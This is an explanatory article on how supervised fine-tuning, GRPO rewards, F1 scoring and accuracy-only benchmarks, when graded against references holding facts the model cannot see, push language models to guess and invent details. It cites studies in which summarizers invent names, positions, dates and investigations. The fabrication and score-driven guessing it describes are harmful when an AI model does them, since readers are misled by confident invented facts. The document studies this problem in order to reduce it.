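# How grading against references containing facts unavailable to the model teaches fabrication

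## What it means to grade against facts the model cannot see

Developers often train and test a language model by comparing its output with a reference, which is a text or answer that the model learns to reproduce or is scored against. A reference may be a journalist's summary of an article, a radiologist's report on a scan, the subtitles of a film or the answer key to a quiz. The comparison makes sense as long as the model could have arrived at what the reference states. But references sometimes contain facts that appear nowhere in the material the model received, and the model can match those only by guessing.

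In an invented example, a local newspaper reports that a cyclist died on Tuesday evening after a collision with a van on Mill Road, that police closed the road for four hours, and that officers want to hear from witnesses. The article doesn't give the cyclist's name or age. The reference summary reads, "A cyclist, 34, has died after a collision with a van." The age is correct, and whoever wrote the summary knew it, but a model given only the article cannot determine it.

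### Two uses of a reference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the reference as a target. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability at each step to every token that could come next. SFT shows the model the article and the reference summary, and adjusts the model's weights so that each token of the reference becomes more probable given the article and the tokens before it. In symbols, it minimizes −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the article and yₜ is the token at position t of the reference. The sum treats "34" and "collision" the same way, although only the collision is in the article. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) made this point about the summarization systems of its day. Most of them maximized the likelihood of the reference, and a summary can be likely in that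 sense even if the document doesn't support it.

A reference can also be used to score a summary that the model writes itself. In evaluation, the score goes into a results table. In reinforcement learning, it becomes a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that turns an input into an output. Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that SFT gives a signal at every token of text somebody else wrote, while reinforcement learning usually gives a single reward for hundreds of tokens that the model wrote itself.

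Much current work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 per question in the original experiments), scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as learning "to become more like the answers marked as correct".

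GRPO can use scores from any source, and there are several ways to compute a score from a reference. For math problems, the reference is usually an answer key. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the simplest form of the rule: 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer, 0 otherwise.

Longer texts need a looser comparison, and the oldest option is to count shared words. *ROUGE* (2004), short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, introduced measures that count the words, word pairs and word sequences a machine's summary shares with summaries written by people. In the simplest recall version, the score is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. The sentence "A cyclist has died after a collision with a van" contains ten of the eleven words in the reference about the cyclist, all but the age.

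Counts like this now serve as rewards too. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU, an overlap measure from machine translation, as the whole reward for GRPO, on a pool of prompts for which people had written 45.2% of the references. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts only selected keywords. A language model lists the key points of a reference and pulls out short keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all, and part of the reward depends on how many of those keywords the policy reproduces in order. An age is short, specific and easy to check, so it is a natural pick for such a list.

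References can still be a good source of reward. Chang and colleagues found that their BLEU-trained models gave more factually grounded answers than models trained with SFT or a learned reward model. The problem comes from facts in a reference that the model cannot see.

The third option is a model judge, a second language model that receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer and returns a verdict. The grading prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper behind the SimpleQA benchmark, allows the verdicts correct, incorrect and not attempted. Unlike word counts, judges can match differently worded answers that mean the same thing. But they sometimes depart from the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers to a set of science questions with unrelated ones and told judges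 to grade by the replacements. The grading accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it kept relying on its own knowledge, while that of the later GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. This failing offers no protection for a fact like the cyclist's age, because a judge has no prior information about an unnamed cyclist that could conflict with the reference's "34".

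### Three ways a fact can be out of reach

An unavailable fact is a fact in the reference that the model could not learn from its input, tools or training. If the model could search the web and a follow-up story gave the cyclist's age, the age would be available. If the cyclist had been a famous athlete whom the article named, the model might have learned the year of birth in training.

The age in the example is absent from the input, and nothing else in the input supplies it. Researchers who work on generating text from data call this mismatch source-reference divergence. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from a dataset of restaurant descriptions, where the reference includes the claim that a place "is reasonably priced" but the source data contain no such information. A survey, *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*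 (2022), attributes the divergence partly to shortcuts in assembling datasets and partly to the tasks themselves, since people bring in outside knowledge when they describe a table or hold a conversation. The divergence also occurs in commercial data. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) could not fully verify about a quarter of the factual claims in human support operators' replies from the records their agent could access.

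When a question comes without a document, the model has to answer from tools or memory, and the fact may be **absent from what it learned in training**. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls such facts arbitrary because no rule leads to them, so a model can know them only if it has learned them. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data is a good guide to the share that never occur. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that if 20% of birthday facts occur once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A fact is also unavailable if it appeared in the training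 data but the model did not retain it.

Finally, some training methods **deliberately withhold a fact from the model but show it to a teacher**. They then train the model (the student) to behave like the teacher, which has this privileged information. In on-policy self-distillation, which Robert and Qader review, teacher and student are the same language model, but the teacher's prompt also contains the reference solution. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes probabilities for each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Suppose the teacher in the cyclist case had the police report in its prompt. After the words "A cyclist," it would put nearly all its probability on "34", and the student would learn to do the same without the report.

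Robert and Qader take a criterion from robotics, that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives at test time. A driving program with access to the exact layout of a scene can teach a program that has only a camera, because the image shows where the other cars are. The age in the newspaper example fails this criterion because the model cannot work it out from the article.

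The categories overlap, since whatever a designer withholds is also missing from the student's input, but they need different fixes. If the reference gives an age that is missing from the input, the designer can cut the age or give the model a longer article. If the model never learned a birthday, the fix is a lookup tool or permission to say "I don't know". If the teacher has too much information, the designer can give it less.

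### Cases that look similar

A wrong reference has a different fault from one that contains facts unavailable to the model. If the summary gave the age as 43, a model trained on it would learn an error, which Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out". Correcting the 43 to 34 makes the reference true, but the age is still unavailable to the model. Fact-checking a dataset therefore does not remove unavailable facts from it.

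A model can get a hard question wrong even when it has everything it needs to answer it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted one. Grading against the right answer is useful here because it rewards reasoning that reaches that answer. More reasoning about the Mill Road article would not help, because the model cannot see the facts it needs. The distinction is less clear in extreme cases. An encrypted message may determine its own decryption, yet no feasible computation finds it, and Kalai and colleagues accept "I don't know" as a valid response to such a request. For practical purposes, the decryption is an unavailable fact.

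**An inferable detail** is the hardest of these to classify. If the article gave the cyclist's date of birth, the model could work out "34" by subtraction, and Maynez and colleagues don't count anything a reader can infer from the document as a hallucination. If it called her a pupil in her final year at school, "17" would be a reasonable guess and "a teenager" a nearly safe one. If it mentioned only a cyclist, the model could still guess from the typical age of cyclists in such stories.

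*Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case of that fallback. The reference for a football story named the new signing as the striker Brian Graham, but the article gave neither his first name nor his position. The summarization model BART wrote "midfielder Scott Graham". Midfielders are common in such stories, so the guess had some basis, but it drew on footballers in general and nothing about this one. There is no sharp line between a weak inference and a guess. How probable a detail should be before a model states it flatly depends on the penalty for a mistake, which a scoring rule sets whether or not its designer thought about it.

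### True, supported, or both

Fabrication means stating a specific detail as fact without evidence for it, even if the detail is true. A model that writes "34" from the Mill Road article alone has fabricated the age, even though 34 is correct, and so has a model that writes "41".

A statement is faithful if the input supports it and factual if it is true, so a lucky guess can be factual without being faithful. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treat the source document as the standard of fact, which removes the distinction, but it follows Maynez and colleagues in keeping the terms separate. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summarization errors, gives an example of the difference. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is factual but unfaithful.

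Agreement with the reference is a third property, and it tracks neither of the others reliably:

| Detail in the model's summary | Does the article support it? | Is it true? | Is it in the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyclist was 34 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The cyclist was 41 | No | No | No |
| The collision was on Mill Road | Yes | Yes | No |

The Mill Road row is the reverse of the age, since here the model had a fact that the reference lacks. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied this kind of mismatch in question answering, where a model often gives the right answer and adds something true that isn't in the short reference. They collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers and compared them with automatic labels. Methods that check whether the reference backs every claim erred mostly by marking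 correct answers as hallucinated. Word-overlap rules of this sort are common in the field, often with a simple cutoff such as a ROUGE score of 0.3 or 0.5. A grader that sees only the reference will thus tend to penalize the street name, which the model read in the article, and to credit the age, which the model made up.

A detail is unfaithful if the input doesn't support it, but it is fabricated only if none of the model's evidence does, including what it learned in training. Maynez and colleagues discuss an article about the race for London mayor that never mentions the year of the election. The human summary and the summary by a fine-tuned GPT model both include "2016". The year is unfaithful to the article, but the model may well have learned it from the large amount of text it was trained on. The same sentence in the model's summary also names a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who does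 not exist. A single output rarely shows whether a correct detail came from memory or luck. Asking the same question several times helps, because answers that vary suggest guessing.

References often contain facts missing from the model's input because the people who wrote them knew more than the input contains and were writing for another purpose. For example, the reference summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined were the opening sentences of BBC articles, which journalists had written to introduce those articles.

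## Why guessing an unavailable fact raises the score

The Mill Road article doesn't give the cyclist's age, but a model can learn from thousands of other articles and their summaries that summaries of road deaths usually give an age, and which ages are common. Whether the model then guesses an age depends on how the training method or the scoring rule treats guesses.

Suppose a newspaper's summaries of fatal accidents always name the hospital where the victim died, but its articles never name it or give any clue to which one it was. The county has four hospitals. St Mary's receives 40% of the victims, the Royal 30%, Northfield 20% and Elm Park 10%.

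### Learning from the reference text

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the average loss over many articles. Where the reference names the hospital, this loss is −(0.4 log q₁ + 0.3 log q₂ + 0.2 log q₃ + 0.1 log q₄), where the q's are the probabilities that the model gives to the four names. The loss is smallest, at 1.28 (in natural logarithms), when the q's equal the true shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

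Other strategies do worse. A model that put all its probability on St Mary's would have no loss on 40% of the articles and an infinite loss on the rest. A model that left the hospital out half the time and otherwise followed the true shares would add log 2 (0.69) to its loss on every article. Since the references always name a hospital, the model with the lowest loss always names one too.

In general, let x be the input, z the hidden fact and y the text. The model that fits the references best is

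p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

The last factor describes what a writer who knew z would have written, and p(z | x) is the probability of z given the input. So the model averages over the informed writers it might have been copying and states each detail at its usual frequency. If it samples its output from these probabilities, it names the right hospital with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30 and is wrong 70% of the time. If it always writes the most likely continuation, it names St Mary's in every summary and is wrong 60% of the time.

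The formula also covers references that sometimes omit the fact. If the newspaper left the hospital out of 30% of its summaries, the model would leave it out 30% of the time too. But that rate would reflect the writers' reasons for omitting it, such as lack of space, which have nothing to do with whether the model knows the hospital.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the same result, which they call policy averaging, for agents that learn to act by copying a teacher. If the student can represent any rule based on what it observes, perfect imitation gives it, for each observation, the average of the teacher's behavior over all the situations that look the same to the student. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher "inimitable" if it behaves differently in situations the student can't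 tell apart.

An example from Weihs and colleagues includes an option comparable to staying silent. An agent faces, say, four doors. The first is worth 1 point, but the agent would have to learn its code by trial and error. The other three are unlocked. One of them gains the agent 2 points, and the other two lose it 2 points each. The teacher knows which door gains 2 points and always opens it. A student that copies the teacher without this knowledge opens one of the three unlocked doors at random and averages −2/3 of a point, although it could have had 1 point every time from the first door. The teacher never needs the first door, so the student never sees it used. Similarly, a journalist who knows the hospital has no reason to show a model how to write the summary without it.

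The averaging result describes the best possible predictor, but a large model may instead memorize the hospital for each article in its training set. That doesn't help on a new article, where the model can only draw on its learned tendency to name a hospital and on how common each one is. The "midfielder" that BART added to a football story, in the example from King and colleagues, looks like a product of this kind of averaging.

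In news headlines, such details can take up much of the training signal. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, found that 35% of 300 titles from Gigaword, a headline-writing dataset, contained facts that the accompanying text didn't support. For example, one title said Microsoft would unveil a new operating system on Thursday, but the text didn't mention the day. They argue that a model giving "Thursday" a high probability there must also invent dates for other stories. The titles with unsupported facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the others. By those figures, about a third of the titles produced nearly half of the total loss, and a model can reduce that part of the loss only by getting better at guessing.

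### Learning from a score

A score can treat silence differently from an error, which the likelihood of a reference cannot. Let a matching detail earn 1 point, silence 0, and a wrong detail −L. If the model's best guess has probability p of matching, stating it earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than 0 only if

p > L / (1 + L).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call this value the correctness threshold. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A designer who dislikes negative scores can create the same incentive by giving errors 0 and abstentions partial credit equal to the threshold. For example, giving "I don't know" 0.75 points discourages the same guesses as a penalty of 3.

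With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making. In the hospital example, the best policy is to write "St Mary's" every time, which earns 0.40 points per article. A model that samples hospitals at their usual frequencies, as likelihood training teaches, earns 0.30, and a silent model earns nothing. Applying this reward after fine-tuning would therefore cut the share of wrong hospitals from 70% to 60%. It would also make the model give the same answer every time, so it would be harder to catch guesses by repeating the question. A penalty of more than two-thirds of a point would make silence the best policy.

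Question answering is usually graded with no penalty for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues state the general result for this case as Observation 1 in their 2025 paper. They call a grader binary if it gives every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers such a grader might accept, abstaining never maximizes its expected score. The grader accepts at least one of a finite number of plausible responses, so at least one of them must have a nonzero chance of being accepted. That response, even if it is a guess at an unknown birthday with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which always gets 0.

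A search engine helps a model find more answers, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, binary grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to find the answer.

Kalai and colleagues define an error by the prompt and the response alone, and they state in the 2025 paper that this definition doesn't cover some errors. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones, no one can see the mistake without knowing what the user meant. They call this "hidden context" and leave it for future work. The cyclist's age is hidden context too, because two newspapers could print identical articles about different accidents, and "34" would be right for one and wrong for the other.

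Their lower bounds on a pretrained model's error rate therefore don't carry over directly to a summary with a hidden age, because they rely on the definition of an error. Observation 1 still seems to apply, because it requires only that the model be unsure which answer the grader will accept. The argument is the same whether the model never learned the fact or the fact was never in its input.

### Scoring a whole text

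Scores for texts that contain many claims, such as summaries and reports, usually combine precision (the share of the output's claims that pass a check) with coverage (the share of the reference's claims that the output reproduces). The most common combination is F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

Suppose a reference contains ten claims and the input supports seven of them. An output with only those seven has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.7, so its F1 is 0.824. Whether adding a guess at an eighth claim raises the F1 depends on what the grader checks precision against and which claims count toward coverage.

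| How the grader scores | Seven supported claims | With a guess that matches | With a guess that misses | The guess pays if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision against the reference, coverage of all ten claims | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.41 |
| Precision against the model's own evidence, coverage of all ten claims | 0.824 | 0.836 | 0.778 | 0.79 |
| Precision against the model's own evidence, coverage of the seven supportable claims | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.933 | Never |

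The 0.41 in the first row is half of 0.824 because of a general property of F1. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) studied programs that label documents and proved that a program with accurate probabilities maximizes F1 by including every label whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. F1 can't exceed 1, so this threshold can't exceed 0.5. Under any version of F1 that checks claims only against the reference, a model therefore never needs to be more than 50% confident in a claim to benefit from including it.

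The bar also drops as the model's information gets worse. If the input supported only three of the ten claims, stating those three would give an F1 of 0.46, and adding a guess would raise the expected score if its chance of being right were above 0.23. "St Mary's", with a 40% chance of being right, falls just short of the bar when the model can support seven claims and clears it easily when it can support three. Lipton and colleagues proved that, in the limiting case, a program with no information to distinguish one item from another maximizes F1 by asserting all of them. They call this behavior undesirable and warn that it can appear when a program tags biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. If the program loses the features that predict a rare term, and the score averages F1 over terms, the best strategy is to apply that term often.

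A grader of the first type also discourages some supported claims, because a claim's effect on the expected score depends on how likely it is to appear in the reference. If the article mentions that police closed the road for four hours, but only 30% of reference summaries would include such a detail, stating it lowers the expected F1 from 0.824 to 0.811. Adding a made-up detail with a 45% chance of matching instead would raise the expected F1 slightly.

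Checking precision against the model's own evidence helps a lot when most of the reference is supportable. A guess then counts as an error even if it matches the reference, so it can raise the score only through coverage. But when only three of ten claims are supportable, the bar for guessing falls from 0.79 to about 0.35. Only the third scheme removes the incentive, because a guess can't add to coverage and always lowers precision. Stoianov and colleagues, who train customer-support agents, found hallucinations in 39.1% of text answers under the second scheme and 32.5% under the third.

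A score that measures only coverage, such as the simplest recall version of ROUGE, doesn't penalize wrong claims, so the threshold is again 0.

### What GRPO does with a lucky match

The arithmetic so far shows which policy has the highest expected score. Training proceeds through many small updates, and whether it reaches that policy depends partly on how GRPO computes them.

Suppose the policy writes eight summaries of the Mill Road article. One gives the age as 34, five give other ages and two give none. The reward is 1 if the age matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so the group's average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. GRPO subtracts the average from each summary's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. This gives the summary's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that summary more or less probable.

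Mroueh (2025) derived the general formula for rewards of 0 and 1 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If a share p of the answers succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). If one answer in eight matches the reference, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that the formula is exact for a finite group, and that the upward and downward pushes balance. Some versions of GRPO use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven here instead of eight. The formula for it in *SPPO* (2026) gives advantages of +2.47 and −0.35.

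The two summaries that leave out the age get the same advantage, −0.38, as the five that make up a wrong one. The six summaries that state an age have an average advantage of +0.13. The update therefore strengthens the tendency to state an age, which may well carry over to the next article, where the number 34 is of no use.

Under a 0-or-1 reward, an abstention can never get a positive advantage. It has the lowest score available, so it falls below the average if any answer in the group matches. If none does, all eight rewards are equal and the update leaves the policy where it was. A penalty for errors changes the picture, as the same eight summaries show:

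| Summary | How many | Advantage if an error scores 0 | Advantage if an error scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the matching age | 1 | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| Gives a wrong age | 5 | −0.38 | −0.71 |
| Gives no age | 2 | −0.38 | +0.71 |

The summary whose guessed age happens to match the reference still gets the largest push in the last column. But the six summaries that give an age now average −0.24, which is lower than the average for the two that don't.

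In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the first kind of reward on factual questions. Their binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which produces the same advantages as 1 and 0 because GRPO removes the difference in scale. When they trained the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B this way, abstentions quickly fell to almost nothing. Across four sets of questions, answered without looking anything up, the original model was right on 32.1%, wrong on 53.1% and abstained on 14.8%. After training, it was right on 36.7%, a rise of 4.6 points, and wrong on 63.3%, a rise of 10.2 points. When the reward instead placed abstentions between right and wrong answers, the model kept a meaningful share of its abstentions.

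These questions covered facts the model might have learned in pretraining, so some of the added accuracy may come from knowledge the model had been too cautious to use. The model has no such knowledge of a fact like the cyclist's age.

### Facts that are hard to guess

Arguably, this matters only if guesses succeed reasonably often. A model that guesses birthdays will match about one in 365. That success rate is far below any realistic threshold for a guess to raise expected F1, so guessing lowers the expected score. Under GRPO, a group of eight guesses spread evenly over the year would contain a match about 2% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from the other 98% of groups.

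The objection is correct for F1, and a designer who scores long texts this way has little reason to worry about invented birthdays. For GRPO it is partly correct. Larger groups are more likely to contain a match, and with the 64 samples per question used in the original GRPO experiments, about 16% of groups would contain one. The formula also gives rare successes the most weight, as Mroueh notes, so a single match among 64 gets an advantage of +7.9. The signal toward guessing is therefore rare but strong, and a binary reward never produces a signal toward abstaining. Many implementations also penalize the policy for drifting from its starting model, which might be enough to cancel such a rare signal.

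The objection fails for supervised fine-tuning because maximizing likelihood doesn't require a guess to have any minimum chance of being right. If every reference gives an age, the best-fitting model always gives one too, even when there are many possible ages and its guess is very unlikely to be right.

Many unavailable facts are much easier to guess than a birthday. The "Thursday" in the Microsoft headline had only seven possible values, and fewer likely ones, since companies seldom launch products at weekends. If a reference calls a restaurant reasonably priced, that phrase fits a large share of restaurants. Stock phrases can be even safer guesses. If 60% of the summaries of fatal collisions say that the victim "died at the scene", a model that adds those words without evidence will be right often enough to exceed the highest threshold for a worthwhile guess under reference-based F1. It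 would gain points on average even with a penalty of 1 point per error.

The model that Wei and colleagues trained also learned to guess even where it was rarely right. The hardest of their four question sets was MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts. The original model answered 10.5% of these questions correctly and 64.7% incorrectly, and abstained on about a quarter. After training with the binary reward, it answered 16.4% correctly and 83.6% incorrectly, and never abstained.

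Grading thus most strongly rewards the details that are easiest to guess, which are probably also the ones readers are least likely to question. They are hard to filter out of training data too. Kang and Hashimoto propose dropping the training examples with the highest loss, because over 80% of the titles with a loss above 40 contained unsupported facts. An age adds 4.1 to the loss if the model spreads its probability evenly over 60 values, while "St Mary's" adds only 0.9, so this filter should catch invented ages more readily than invented hospitals.

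### Scores that never enter training

The other objection is that a benchmark score doesn't change the model's weights, so a test that rewards guessing only mismeasures the model and can't teach it anything.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use scores to choose data, architectures, training methods and which models to release. If developers report only accuracy, a method that makes models guess more will look like an improvement. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still get fewer points than a fair answer containing invented facts.

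Two OpenAI models illustrate the choice a developer faces. On the SimpleQA questions, Kalai and colleagues measured the following:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

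They also tested a fix in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. Accuracy also fell for models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. A team that judged the fix by accuracy alone would have rejected it in all four cases, though stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question makes the fix look better.

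This reply is more convincing about the direction of the pressure than about its size. The experiment shows that a developer who relied on an accuracy table would reject a useful fix, but not that any developer has done so. Companies also consider hallucination rates, user complaints and much else before they release a model. Selection is slower and less precise than a gradient update, but it also affects models whose training never used a reference containing unavailable facts, because it requires only a leaderboard that counts declining to answer as an error.

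## News summaries and biographies whose references say more than the source

Training a summarizer takes many documents with matching summaries. The easy way to get them is to find existing text that resembles a summary. King and colleagues note that dataset builders have used headlines as summaries of news articles and encyclopedia entries as summaries of the works they cite. Much of the early evidence about references containing facts missing from the source comes from two such datasets, XSum for news and WikiBio for biographies. Most of the models studied date from before 2023 and are weak by current standards.

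### The first sentence of a BBC article

XSum, short for "extreme summarization", pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the article's original introductory sentence, and the model gets only the text that followed it. Journalists usually give a person's full name and position at the first mention and only a surname after that, so removing the introduction often removes the only full name in the article.

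The introductions also follow set patterns. King and colleagues looked at 43 XSum summaries about football signings. All of them gave the player's full name, 88% gave his position and 78% gave the length of the deal, often without support in the article. A model trained on such summaries learns to fill in these details even when the article doesn't provide them. When BART summarized a story about the striker Brian Graham, it called him "midfielder Scott Graham" and described his free transfer as a loan "until the end of the season".

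Maynez and colleagues measured how common this is. They drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and one from each of four models trained on XSum. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article and marked the words that the article didn't support, ignoring the quality of the writing. They distinguished words that added information from words that misrepresented something in the article. A summary counted as unfaithful if it contained at least one word that all three annotators had marked.

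| Who wrote the summary | Adds unsupported information | Misrepresents the article | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalist (the reference) | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| PtGen, a recurrent network that can copy words | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S, a convolutional network | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S, a transformer trained from scratch | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S, a transformer with pretrained weights | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% |

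The models added unsupported information nearly as often as the journalists did, as one would expect from likelihood training. But they misrepresented articles more than twice as often as the journalists did. The references can't explain that difference, which looks like misreading.

Like the journalists, the models added information that wasn't in the articles, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the unfaithful model summaries with Wikipedia and Google. BertS2S did best, but 73.1% of its summaries were unfaithful and only 7.8% were both unfaithful and true. The study reports that over 90% of hallucinations were erroneous. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and didn't check them. A model summary counted as true only if all three annotators found support for everything in it, so some of the summaries that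 failed probably mixed true additions with a false one.

### The wrong investigation

A model can also replace a fact stated in the article with something it learned from references. In *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) gave three XSum-trained models a news article about a witness in the House committee's investigation of the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. BART wrote about the "House Intelligence Committee's Russia investigation", PEGASUS about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and BRIO about the special counsel's investigation into "Russia's meddling". XSum's references mention the Russia investigation several times.

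XSum's test set would probably have hidden the problem. Its training and test articles were split at random, so they cover the same years and often the same running stories. Choubey and colleagues point out that "Russia's meddling" would likely have been correct in an XSum article about a Trump investigation. They grouped the test articles by how many four-word sequences each article's reference shared with the training references. ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, was up to five times higher for the most similar group than for the least similar one, so some of a model's average score comes from stories whose wording it has already seen.

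To test whether the models took facts from the article or from their training, the same researchers edited the articles. They picked 50 names, dates and other entities that were common in the training references, then changed or inserted the matching fact in a test article. In one case they changed a painting's completion date from 1602 to 1802, and a model still called it a 17th-century work. Across 300 trials, BART models trained on all 204,000 examples gave the new fact 34% of the time, left it out 30% of the time and got it wrong 36% of the time.

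Models trained on fewer, more varied references did better. Limiting each four-word sequence to 25 occurrences in the training references left about 136,000 examples. Models trained on these gave the new fact in 45% of trials and a wrong one in 29%. With a limit of two occurrences and 44,000 examples, errors fell to 24%, mostly because the models left the fact out more often. The extra 68,000 examples in the full dataset made BART worse at reporting what an article said, but raised its average ROUGE score because so many test references resemble them.

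### Better support, lower scores

Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words, correlated only weakly with annotators' judgments of faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.20. The correlation was 0.43 for an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text follows from another. In PtGen's summary of the article about the London mayoral race, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had won. The first name, the party and the result were all wrong, but the sentence had a ROUGE-1 of 45.7, far above PtGen's average of 30.0.

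If references are full of unsupported details, a model that avoids them should score lower. In *CaPE* (2023), Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues trained BART on XSum after removing references with low entity precision, which is the percentage of a reference's named-entity words (people, places, dates and so on) that also appear in the article. This left 50,270 of 204,017 examples. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.70 to 41.66, and entity coverage, the percentage of the reference's entities that the model's summary also contains, fell from 53.7% to 42.6%.

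Anyone comparing the two models by these numbers would choose the one trained on the unsupported references. The coverage measure counts every entity in the reference, including those the article never mentions, so part of the drop is an intended effect of the filter. It is hard to tell how large that part is, because the filtered model also had only a quarter of the training data and the comparison doesn't include a faithfulness score for either model.

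Another experiment in *CaPE* avoids most of this confusion by starting from a BART model already trained on all of XSum. A little more training on well-supported references raised the share of the entities in its summaries that appear in the article from 63.8% to 69.8%. Coverage of the reference's entities fell from 53.7% to 51.6%. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 44.5, a much smaller drop than four points.

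The researchers also trained the model further on badly supported references, which they selected by checking the grammatical relations in each summary against the article. The share of the model's summaries free of unsupported relations fell from 34.8% to 18.2%, yet the less faithful model scored higher on coverage of the reference's entities, at 57.4%. Its ROUGE-1 fell to 42.6, however, and training on a second set of bad references, selected by entity precision, lowered coverage too.

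In the cleanest test, which did not retrain the summarizer, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, 2021) replaced suspect entities in BART's finished XSum summaries with entities of the same type from the article. This changed 13.3% of the summaries. In those, the share of questions about the summary that could be answered correctly from the article rose from 22.5% to 25.6%, while ROUGE-L, which rewards words that match the reference in the same order, fell from 38.6 to 36.6. Only the entities had changed, so the substitutions caused the drop in ROUGE-L.

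### Removing bad references or rewriting them

The obvious remedy is to remove references that go beyond their source. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, removed every XSum example whose reference contained an entity missing from the article, which left 110,745 of about 204,000. The share of generated summaries with such an entity fell from 76.9% to 69.3%, and ROUGE barely changed, from 35.2 to 34.8. One likely reason for the small effect is that their BART model had already been trained on all of XSum, so training on the filtered version had to undo a learned tendency to add such entities.

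Flores and Cohan also tried a medical dataset, in which the inputs are abstracts of Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of medical research) and the references are expert-written summaries. Some of these references contain the sentence "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that the abstract doesn't give. Models trained on them learn the sentence and fill in wrong dates. Removing every example with an unsupported entity left 245 of 3,568 examples, too few to train on comfortably. The share of outputs with an unsupported entity fell from 69.3% to 37.1%, but ROUGE also fell, from 44.7 to 31.9. When they deleted only the sentences with unsupported entities, they kept 3,479 examples and the rate still fell to 42.1%.

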